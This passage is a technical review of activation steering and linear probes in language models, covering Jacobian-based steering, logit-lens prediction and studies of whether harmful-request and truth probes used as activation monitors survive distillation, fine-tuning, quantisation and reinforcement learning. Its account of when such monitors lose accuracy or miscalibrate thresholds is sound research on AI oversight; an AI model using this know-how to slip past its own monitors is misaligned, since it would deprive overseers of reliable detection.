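A moderate ridge term is a similar compromise in high dimensions. It shrinks the component of μ along an axis with variance e by the factor λ/(e + λ), relative to an axis with no within-class variance. With λ = 10τ, a component whose variance is 1,000 times the average keeps 1% of its length, and one with average variance keeps 91%. This helps if the classes differ by accident along a few very noisy axes, which would explain why intermediate directions sometimes steer better than the mean difference. With λ = 0.01τ, the component with average variance also falls to 1%, leaving mostly the low-variance axes on which Emneby and colleagues' unregularised probes failed. They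 recommend choosing the ridge term by how well the resulting direction changes the output, since choosing it by accuracy favours a different range of λ.

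## What happens to a steering vector in the layers after it is added?

Two models could compute identical activations through layer 13 but have different weights in the later layers. The mean difference at layer 13 would then be the same in both models, as would the covariance matrix and the sampling error. Adding the mean difference to the activations at that layer could still transform one model's output and leave the other's unchanged.

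Let f(h) be the output that the later layers compute from an activation h, such as the logits for the next token. Then

f(h + av) = f(h) + a Jv + remainder

Here J is the Jacobian of all the later layers, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every coordinate of h. Adding av to h changes the output by aJv, to first order. If Jv = 0, the vector has almost no effect at small strengths, even if it is exactly the concept's direction. If the output is a single number, such as the logit difference m between two answers, J has one row, which is the gradient of m. Steerability is then roughly the dot product of this gradient with v, averaged over inputs, as long as the model responds almost linearly.

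### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the true mean differences are (1, 0) for concept A and (0, 1) for concept B. Both have a paired SNR of 0.1, so with 250 pairs each estimate has a perpendicular error of about 0.2, or 11°. The later layers multiply the first coordinate by 3 to get A's logit difference and the second by 0.01 to get B's.

| Vector added at strength 1 | Angle from true direction | Change in A's logit difference | Change in B's logit difference |
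|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate, (1, 0.2) | 11° | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| B's estimate, (0.2, 1) | 11° | 0.6 | 0.01 |

A's vector multiplies the odds of its answer by 20, and B's by 1.01. The error in B's vector also affects the output 60 times as much as the correct part does, because the error lies along a coordinate that the later layers amplify. Increasing the steering strength doesn't help, since it magnifies both parts equally. In a real model, the error would spread over thousands of directions, so less of it would fall on one that the later layers amplify.

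Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found something similar in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the "sharp" directions, along which the loss on a target token curves most as the steering vector changes. The curvature matrix is the sum of JᵀHJ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and a term from the curvature of the later layers. Azizi and colleagues expect JᵀHJ to dominate. If it does, the sharp directions are those that J amplifies most.

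In one Llama test, the sharp component made up only 2.6% of the mean difference's squared length, so removing it turned the vector by 9°. Yet the removal reduced the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions by a factor of three to four. The trimmed vector also beat the original in all 25 comparisons on generated text.

The paper's claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour has weaker support. In all 36 conditions, steering along these directions left the wrong token more probable for more than half of the inputs, but random directions did the same for 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The paper's score compares two probabilities after steering but doesn't subtract the difference between them before steering, so a vector that has no effect can count as a reversal if the wrong token was already more probable.

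In one of their control tests, which bears directly on eigengaps, the 15 directions of greatest activation variance and the 15 sharpest directions had a mean principal-angle cosine of 0.077. Two random subspaces would give about the same value. The eigenvectors of an activation covariance matrix are therefore of little use for predicting which directions the later layers amplify.

### How far does the linear approximation reach?

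The remainder limits how strongly we can steer before aJv stops predicting the result. If moving the activation by a distance x changes J by at most Lx in operator norm, the remainder has length at most

L a²‖v‖² / 2

The part of a steering vector's effect that a first-order approximation leaves out grows with the square of the steering strength, while the first-order effect grows in proportion to the strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the first-order effect of steering through a single layer and finds that the terms it neglects also grow quadratically.

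For example, suppose steering with strength a raises a logit difference by ga − ka²/2, where g is the initial slope and k is the curvature. The gain peaks at g²/(2k) when a = g/k, and stronger steering reduces it. With k = 0.5, the peak gain is 1 if g = 1 but 0.01 if g = 0.1. A larger strength can't make up for a small Jv if the curvature stays the same.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, turns this idea into a radius. Let g, h and c be the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss along the steering direction at a particular input. (This h is a number, not the activation.) The linear term is then ga, and the next two terms are ha²/2 and ca³/6. The post requires the sizes of those two terms to add up to at most a fraction τ of the linear term:

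|h|a²/2 + |c|a³/6 ≤ τ|g|a

Dividing by a and solving the quadratic gives the largest permitted strength:

a = 4τ|g| / (|h| + √(h² + (8/3)τ|g||c|))

With g = 1, h = 2, c = 6 and the default τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.37. The formula ignores terms above third order, so it doesn't guarantee that the real model stays nearly linear inside the radius. It can also underestimate the radius, because the quadratic and cubic terms may cancel.

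The post tested the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and directions from seven methods. The predicted and measured radii had correlations of 0.49 to 0.80, excluding inputs for which the comparison couldn't be resolved. Gemma was the only model in which including the second and third derivatives clearly improved on using the slope alone. At a strength of 1, the linear approximation failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. That figure doesn't apply directly to other studies, because the size of a push at strength 1 depends on the vector's length.

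Steering can still work outside the linear range. On a benchmark that requires a model to lose dangerous knowledge but keep its other abilities, the standard strength worked at 3 to 54 times the radius. Limiting the strength to the radius removed less of the knowledge and damaged the other abilities too much, whatever the tolerance. In a test on personality traits, strengths based on the radius did better than the strongest fixed strength for 37 of 45 prompts according to one judge model, but for only 21 according to another. The radius is therefore more useful for deciding whether a first-order explanation applies than for choosing a strength.

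### Reading the answer before the last layer

J is expensive to compute for many inputs and layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa uses a cheaper measure based on the model's output matrix W, which converts the final activation into logits. At layer l, the measure is

A(l) = the share of prompts for which W·norm(hₗ) gives the correct next token the highest logit

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. This applies the output matrix to an intermediate activation as if no layers remained, a technique called the logit lens, and it requires no training.

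Billa built 25 pairs of contrasting answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with the same number of prompts for each answer and consistent wording. The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with the target answer and prompts with the other answer. Billa then measured how much the vector raised the target's probability on the other prompts. Up to 24 pairs had usable results in each of five models. The rank correlation between a pair's highest A at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91.

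The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The last column shows the target token's rank among roughly 256,000 tokens when the output matrix is applied to the steering vector itself.

| Contrast | Highest A | Largest rise in target probability | Rank of target token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 0.415 | 0.132 | 8 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 | 3 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 | 15,198 |
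| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 | 1 |
| Singular or plural | 0.142 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 | 220,916 |

The even–odd contrast has a moderate A but hardly steers the model, because its vector doesn't point towards the target token. A measures whether the output matrix can decode the answer from the activation, but steering depends on what the vector adds to the activation.

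Much of the correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Among those with A above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations was computed from only 9 to 14 concepts. A also depends on whether the model can answer the question. In an analysis of five broader families, including arithmetic and geography, A was at most 0.17 on prompts that Gemma answered wrongly.

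These broader families also differ in prompt format and number of possible answers. Across them, the correlation between A and steerability was only 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributes this to the uncontrolled differences between the families, which may be right. But the p-value implies only about 14 observations, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, which is too wide to establish that the relationship disappears. Still, the strong correlations apply only to carefully matched concepts.

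### What the logit lens leaves out

Using the logit lens to predict steering means assuming that the remaining layers pass the vector on unchanged, which is most plausible near the output. In Gemma's 26 layers, A was zero up to layer 15 for all five broader families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, but a logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer. On the family of sequences such as days and months, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

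Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to adjust each activation before applying the output matrix. Comparing its accuracy with A gives three regimes:

- If the network can't recover the answer, Billa concludes that the model hasn't represented the concept yet and that no method can steer it at that layer.
- If the network succeeds but A is low, the concept is present but doesn't line up with the output matrix, so the mean difference should fail and a nonlinear method might work.
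- If A is high, the mean difference should work.

The prediction that no method can work is too strong, because it relies on the failure of one kind of network. Calling the middle regime "nonlinearly encoded" is also questionable, since the logistic probe could separate the answers with a linear boundary at every layer. The results fit better with a linear direction that the later layers don't convert into the target token.

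Refusal shows another limit of the measure. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering changed refusal from layer 8 of 16 onwards. To predict this, Billa used how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts instead of A. The main results cover only one-token answers. Refusal and sycophancy can take many forms, and the proposed extensions to longer answers still need systematic tests.

The study also measured how sensitive the output is to random perturbations. At each layer, it added ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and divided the average change in the logits by the vectors' length. For small perturbations, this estimates the typical length of Jε for a random unit vector ε. Across layers and families in Gemma, sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.71 with steering success. Billa interprets high sensitivity as a sign of unstable representations. Depth could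 also explain the correlation, because sensitivity generally fell towards the later layers, where steering worked best, and the reported correlation doesn't control for layer. The average effect of random vectors doesn't show how large Jv is for a particular v.

### Steering along the directions that J amplifies

We can use the Jacobian to find steering vectors that the later layers respond to, rather than choosing vectors from examples. Ayyub and Strand do this in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* with a method called Power Steering. For a given prompt, they take the Jacobian J from a source layer to a later target layer and steer at the source layer with J's top right singular vectors. The first of these is the unit vector v with the largest ‖Jv‖.

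The algorithm never writes out the whole Jacobian:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Jv by automatic differentiation.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv), which requires another pass back through the layers.
4. Scale the result to length one and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the component along singular vector i by σᵢ², so the component along the first singular vector comes to dominate. If σ₁ is twice σ₂, the second component shrinks fourfold relative to the first in each round, or about a thousandfold in five rounds. To find several singular vectors, the method runs the same steps on several starting vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular. This takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

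On seven evaluations of risky AI behaviour in Qwen3 14B, Ayyub and Strand found that Power Steering had stronger effects than the mean difference and transferred better between evaluations. It performed almost as well as MELBO, which needs more compute because it searches directly for the fixed-size vector that most changes a later layer. MELBO did modestly better when a language model judged sampled text.

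The comparison with the mean difference can favour Power Steering because it supplies many candidate vectors and the mean difference supplies only one. In an earlier version of the experiment, the experimenter picked the best of 12 singular vectors by their effects on the evaluation questions. At high strengths, that vector also increased how often the model failed to choose an answer, which the mean difference never did.

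If the Jacobian's largest singular value were much larger than the second, the later layers would amplify one direction much more than any other, and the algorithm would converge quickly. By Wedin's theorem, that direction would also stay similar for another prompt whose Jacobian differed by much less than the gap between the two values. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that a few singular values dominate the Jacobians of individual layers in Gemma 2 2B. It also reports similar singular value profiles across inputs, but these don't guarantee similar directions.

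A wide gap between the singular values wouldn't mean that the amplified direction represents the intended concept. In the two-coordinate example, the singular values are 3 and 0.01, but the top singular vector steers concept A, so it doesn't help someone who wants B. Steering can still be possible without a gap. If both singular values were 3, the later layers would amplify every direction in the plane equally, and the algorithm could return any of them.

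A method that targets a particular concept has to weigh the intended effect against everything else the vector changes. *SteerCheck* (2026) gives a small-strength formula for this trade-off. If the side effect on neutral text must equal κ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the change in the behaviour is about

√(2κ) · (v·q) / √(vᵀFv)

where q is the gradient of the behaviour score and F measures how strongly each direction changes the predictions on neutral text. Doubling the length of v changes nothing, so the formula compares directions fairly. The best direction is F⁻¹q. This has the same form as the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹μ, with the model's response replacing the statistics of the examples, so a large condition number can again amplify errors.

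Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, compute a version of this direction separately for each input, with a ridge term to stabilise the inverse. Their method extends dual steering, which Park and colleagues used on the final activation, to earlier layers. They tested it on three kinds of verb inflection, such as changing "run" to "runs". When both methods changed the concept by the same amount, the mean difference disturbed unrelated tokens more than their method did, by a median factor of 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama 3 8B and 1.8 in Qwen3 8B, though it did better in about 30% of cases. In the 8B models, their method takes up to a few hundred partial forward passes for each input, whereas a mean difference can be reused without further computation.

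### Turning the activation or lengthening it

The same steering vector changes different activations by different amounts, even before the later layers act on them. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the steering direction. Adding a vector of length 5 turns it by 27° and makes it 12% longer. If the activation has length 50, the same vector turns it by only 6° and hardly changes its length.

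In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these two effects. Let s be the unit steering direction, r the activation's length and p the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. They replace the activation with

βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) p)

where γ is the desired cosine with the steering direction and β sets the new length. With β = 1, steering turns the activation without changing its length.

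Researchers compared six steering methods on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes detected these concepts almost as well after they scaled every activation to length one. Probes that used only the length did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts was in the activation's direction.

The activation's length still affected text quality. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 with γ fixed at 0.7 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the behaviour scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. A more specific possibility is that the next layer changes the direction of a longer activation less. In most transformers, each layer normalises its input, so lengthening the activation barely changes the output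 that the next layer adds to it. Nobody has tested whether this explains the lower perplexity, and the experiments covered only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through.

### Why one vector has opposite effects on different inputs

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain uneven steering by how concepts overlap. For each input, they take the difference between the activations with and without an instruction to express the concept, and treat it as the axis of a cylinder. They split the steering vector into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and use a plane to summarise the most important perpendicular variation. In some "sensitive sectors" of the plane, the perpendicular part helps to produce the concept, while in others it delays or suppresses the concept.

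The hypothesis implies that we can't tell from the axis where these sectors lie. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference vector. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 1) could be one unit each of two perpendicular concepts or a single concept that points diagonally.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, it took higher strengths both to make the concept appear and to make the text incoherent. They take this as evidence that the two parts have different roles. But they didn't lengthen the rest of the vector to compensate, and shortening the vector would by itself have both effects. If a typical difference lies 70° from the mean difference, as in the earlier example with a paired SNR of 0.1, removing the perpendicular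 part leaves a third of the vector's length.

They also compared pairs of inputs and found that pairs with similar difference vectors did not tend to show the concept at similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if some inputs were already closer to expressing the concept, or if the later layers responded differently to each input.

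The Jacobian can explain sensitive sectors without a cylinder. Let q be the gradient of the concept score at one input. To first order, steering changes the score by a(q·v), so perpendicular directions on the same side as q raise the score and those on the opposite side lower it. Suppose two inputs have the same axis, (1, 0), and receive the same steering vector, (1, 0.5). If q is (1, 1) at the first input and (1, −3) at the second, the score changes by 1.5a at the first and −0.5a at the second, even though both inputs respond equally to a push along the axis.

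The impossibility argument rules out predictions based only on the steering vector and the input's difference vector, neither of which determines q. But a researcher with access to the model can compute q with one backward pass and use it to predict, at least for small strengths, which inputs the vector will push the wrong way.

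## Does a linear probe keep working after the model is trained further?

A probe depends only on the activations at its own layer, not on later layers, but further training changes those activations. Whenever a developer releases a new checkpoint, anyone monitoring the model with a probe has to decide whether to keep it or collect labelled examples and fit a new one.

We can treat the new checkpoint as a perturbation of the old one. Further training changes the mean difference from μ to μ′ and the within-class covariance from Σ to Σ′, while the probe's weights w stay the same. The probe loses accuracy if the concept's direction rotates away from w. It also loses accuracy if the classes move closer together relative to their spread, but in that case a newly fitted probe would do worse too.

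### How much separation does a fixed probe keep?

In the new checkpoint, the probe's average scores for the two classes differ by w·μ′, and its scores within each class have variance wᵀΣ′w. The separation between the classes, in standard deviations, is therefore

(w·μ′) / √(wᵀΣ′w)

The best linear detector for the new checkpoint is the discriminant Σ′⁻¹μ′. Substituting it for w gives a separation of √(μ′ᵀΣ′⁻¹μ′). The fixed probe therefore keeps this share of the available separation:

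share = (w·μ′) / [√(wᵀΣ′w) √(μ′ᵀΣ′⁻¹μ′)]

If the classes have equal variance in every direction, Σ′ cancels and the share is the cosine of the angle between w and μ′. If w also points along the old mean difference, that angle is the rotation θ, so the share is cos θ.

With unequal variances, the share depends on which way the concept's direction rotated. Suppose w lies along the first axis, where the variance is 1, and the mean difference has rotated 30° from w towards a second axis with variance s. Then the share is 1/√(1 + tan²30°/s).

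| Variance s along the second axis | Separation with the fixed probe | Separation with the best new probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1/4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

The fixed probe performs equally well in all three cases. The share falls because a new probe could exploit the component along the second axis, and the less the activations vary along that axis, the more it would gain. A low share therefore doesn't mean that the old probe has become less accurate. If the old probe was the best one for the old checkpoint, its separation changes by the factor

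share × (best separation now / best separation before)

so a checkpoint with better-separated classes can make up for a rotation. The share also stays the same if we measure each coordinate in different units, but the rotation angle doesn't. For both reasons, the angle alone can't predict how well a probe will transfer.

### Four base models and eight successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works after two kinds of further training. For each of four base models, DeepSeek had trained a distilled successor on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and the base model's developer had trained an instruction-tuned successor as its own chat model.

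The probes were logistic regressions trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Some words in the safe prompts are deliberately alarming, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so each test used a type of prompt that was absent from the probe's training data. The "safety direction" is the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the base model.

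| Base model | Successor | Rotation of safety direction | AUC on base model | AUC of same probe on successor | AUC of new probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
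| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Small losses remain possible, because the 95% intervals for the distilled models extend as low as −0.045. Those intervals are also too narrow, since the eight training sets overlap.

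To test whether the safety direction is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the different ways of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. So distillation seems to typically rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35°.

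The probes also transferred to the successor models on an independent test set from OR-Bench, which contained 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts. The base models' AUCs were lower here, from 0.669 to 0.840, but moving the probes to the successors changed the AUCs by only −0.015 to +0.053. A classifier that used only the text reached 0.640, compared with 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by as little as 0.03 on the independent set. Some of what transferred may therefore be a response to alarming wording rather than to harm.

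### Why did the probes keep 88% to 98%?

Tsatsos converted each AUC into a class separation and divided the transferred probe's separation by that of a new probe trained on the successor. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the new probes' separation, compared with the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicts. The table also shows the AUC expected if this share equalled cos θ, calculated from the average AUCs above.

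| Base model | cos θ | Share kept | AUC on distilled model if share were cos θ | Measured AUC | Variance s that would give the measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.889 | 0.903 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 3.2 |

Even the full cos θ loss would have changed the AUC by only −0.045 to +0.001, partly because a new probe separated the classes better in every successor than the original probe did in the base model. In Qwen2.5 32B, this improvement would have cancelled the whole effect of a 30° rotation. The stable AUCs are therefore less surprising than they seem from the angles alone.

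The paper attributes the shares above cos θ to the fact that a probe's score ignores movement perpendicular to w, but this explanation is incomplete. If w had pointed along the old mean difference, any rotation would have been towards directions perpendicular to w, and with equal variances the probe would have kept exactly cos θ.

A probe can keep the same separation after the mean difference rotates if its weight vector w wasn't aligned with the original mean difference, which is usually true of trained probes. For example, let w = (1, 0, 0), and suppose the mean difference moves from (1, 0.4, 0) to (1, 0, 0.4). This is a 30° rotation, but the component along w is still 1, so the probe's separation doesn't change. If the variance is equal in every direction, the probe achieves 0.93 of the best possible separation after the rotation, compared with 0.86 for a probe aligned with the original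 mean difference.

The other possibility is that the safety direction rotated towards directions with high variance, where a new probe would gain little. The last column of the table gives the variance this would require, relative to the variance along w. A sketch in the paper instead shows the safety direction rotating partly into a direction along which the prompts barely vary, which by the formula would push the share below cos θ.

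The excess may also be partly due to chance, since the interval around it excludes zero only for Qwen2.5-Math. For the instruction-tuned models, the difference between the share and cos θ was positive in two families and negative in the other two. Choosing between the explanations would require computing w·μ′, wᵀΣ′w and the variance along the new component directly.

### A stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

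An operator who uses a probe as a filter has to choose a threshold score above which the probe flags a request. The AUC can't show whether that threshold still works after further training. If training adds the same vector c to every activation, every score moves by w·c, which leaves their order and the AUC unchanged. But if a probe flags 35% of benign prompts and their scores are normally distributed, raising every score by half a standard deviation makes it flag 55%.

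Something like this happened to the distilled models. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Thresholds also did not carry over between data sets within a single base model. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Even a probe with a stable AUC therefore needs a new threshold for each new checkpoint or source of prompts.

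### Where fixed probes fail

A larger benchmark found frequent failures after much lighter training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and unsafe prompts of the kind in XSTest. The probes read six layers of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan then applied them unchanged after two kinds of update, quantisation and fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA. Quantisation stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA trains a small correction to the weight matrices, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

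| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation adjusted to activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

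The cases aren't independent. The 720 LoRA cases come from just 24 combinations of model, concept and training data, each tested at six layers with five versions of the probe. But the difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models.

The losses also varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the XSTest probes. AUC understated some of the damage. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

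In most of the failures, the updated activations still contained the information. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases tested. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations to the old ones. Applying the old probe, with weights w, to Ah gives the same scores as applying the weights Aᵀw to the new activation h, so the repaired probe is still linear. This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but the probes for personal information did much better, reaching 0.853–0.861 compared with 0.855 originally.

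Light fine-tuning can do more damage than a rotation of 35°. Take the earlier detector with an AUC of 0.77, which relied almost entirely on a low-variance axis, and add a third axis, so that Σ = diag(9, 0.01, 0.01) and μ = (1, 0.1, 0). Suppose training moves the small component of μ from the second axis to the third, so that μ′ = (1, 0, 0.1). The mean difference rotates by only 8°, but the old detector's AUC falls to 0.53. A new detector would get 0.77 again. A probe that used the old mean difference as its weights would stay at 0.59, because it barely relies on the small component.

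Duan suggests that personal information may lie along such low-variance directions but didn't measure the variances. In the repair tests, the probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, only one of which involved personal information. This rules out another suggestion as the main reason, that fine-tuning on personal information changed the part of the representation that these probes use.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree, since they differ in concepts, training and prompt format. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of plain text, whereas Duan used only the final token of a chat-formatted prompt. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the worst loss at any layer was 0.030. However, that figure is for mean-difference probes, which are the more robust choice in the example above.

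### Fixed and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Comparing a fixed probe with one refitted at each checkpoint shows roughly how much of a drop in probe performance refitting can reverse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this comparison for a version of Olmo 3 7B trained on code with reinforcement learning. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting words and then asks for one name's task. The probe has to identify that task from the activation at the end of the prompt.

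During training, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from missing information, because a linear probe fitted to limited data may fail to find information that is still present. The fall in the refitted probe's accuracy is also uncertain, because they report elsewhere that a refitted probe showed no clear trend in the same training run. The model's own accuracy on the task fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on prompts with ten pairs.

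How much the model changes matters more than which training method is used. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried versions of three of the base models and of Qwen2.5-Math that had been trained further only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. These models had changed too little to be a useful test of whether a probe keeps working after reinforcement learning.

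### When training changes what the model believes

A fixed probe can also seem to fail because its labels no longer describe the model. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about a fictional AI company. They either trained the finished chat model directly or used "grafting", where they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the chat model. They fitted a truth probe to the unmodified chat model, using statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, and applied it unchanged to the modified models.

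The table gives AUCs after training on the documents, averaged over four document sets. The system prompt is about PRISM-4, the fictional company's AI system.

| Model | Version | True or false statements | Same, with system prompt | Real or unreal names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3 14B | Grafted | 0.991 | 0.915 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3 14B | Trained directly | 0.980 | 0.871 | 0.649 |
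| Llama 3.3 70B | Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trained directly | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.819 |

The AUCs in the first column may overstate the probe's performance, since the probe also scored a perfect 1.000 on its own training statements. When Nutter and colleagues trained the probe on three of the four subjects and tested it on the fourth, the AUC averaged 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama.

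In Qwen, the last column fell much further than the first. The unreal names included well-known fictional characters and names the researchers had made up, none of which appeared in the training documents. Direct training made the model more likely to call such names real. When asked, the unmodified model gave "real" an average probability 87 percentage points higher for real names than for made-up ones, and after direct training the difference was 31 points. Even a probe that perfectly tracks what the model believes should then be less accurate about which names are real.

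Llama doesn't fit this account as well. Its answers changed about as much, with the difference falling from 78 to 23 points, but the probe's AUC on names barely changed. The probe still ranked real and made-up names about as well, but the gap between its average probabilities for the two groups shrank from 29 points to 11, so a fixed threshold would no longer have separated them reliably.

A fixed probe can also perform better after later training. In Qwen, the probe's AUC on names rose to 0.91 after a further round of fine-tuning on conversations, above the 0.844 it achieved on the model it was trained on.

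### Probes that last through pretraining

A model's weights change far more over most of pretraining than in a short fine-tuning run. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict which benchmark questions a model would answer correctly, then applied them to later checkpoints. Their best probe is a small transformer that takes the activations of every layer as input.

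On OLMo 3 7B, a probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the final pretraining checkpoint, more than 1.2 million steps later. On Apertus 8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, where a new probe reached 0.786. Another design, which learned adjustments to the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo.

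Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correct answers doesn't depend on the specific weights. A simpler possibility is that the probe has learned which questions are hard, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. One of their tests supports this. They added random noise to a checkpoint's weights until its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe still ranked the questions about as well, with an AUC of about 0.76, but its predicted average only fell from 0.52 to 0.46, so it missed most of the drop in score.

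These results are weak evidence about linear probes. The linear version had an average AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint where it was trained, so its performance had little room to fall.

### What would an eigengap bound need?

To apply the theorems from earlier sections to a new checkpoint, we have to name the matrix that changed and measure the change. If the probe is the leading principal component of paired differences, the matrix is their second-moment matrix M. Running the same pairs through the new checkpoint gives M′, and the bound used earlier for sampling error becomes

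sin θ ≤ 2‖M′ − M‖ / gap

If the component rotates by 30°, for example, M must have changed by at least a quarter of the gap.

For mean differences, such as the safety directions that Tsatsos measured, the bound is sin θ ≤ ‖μ′ − μ‖/‖μ‖. The rotations of 17° to 35° therefore mean that further training changed the mean difference by at least 29% to 57% of its length. For a probe that inverts the covariance matrix, the earlier condition-number bound applies, with Σ′ − Σ and μ′ − μ as the errors.

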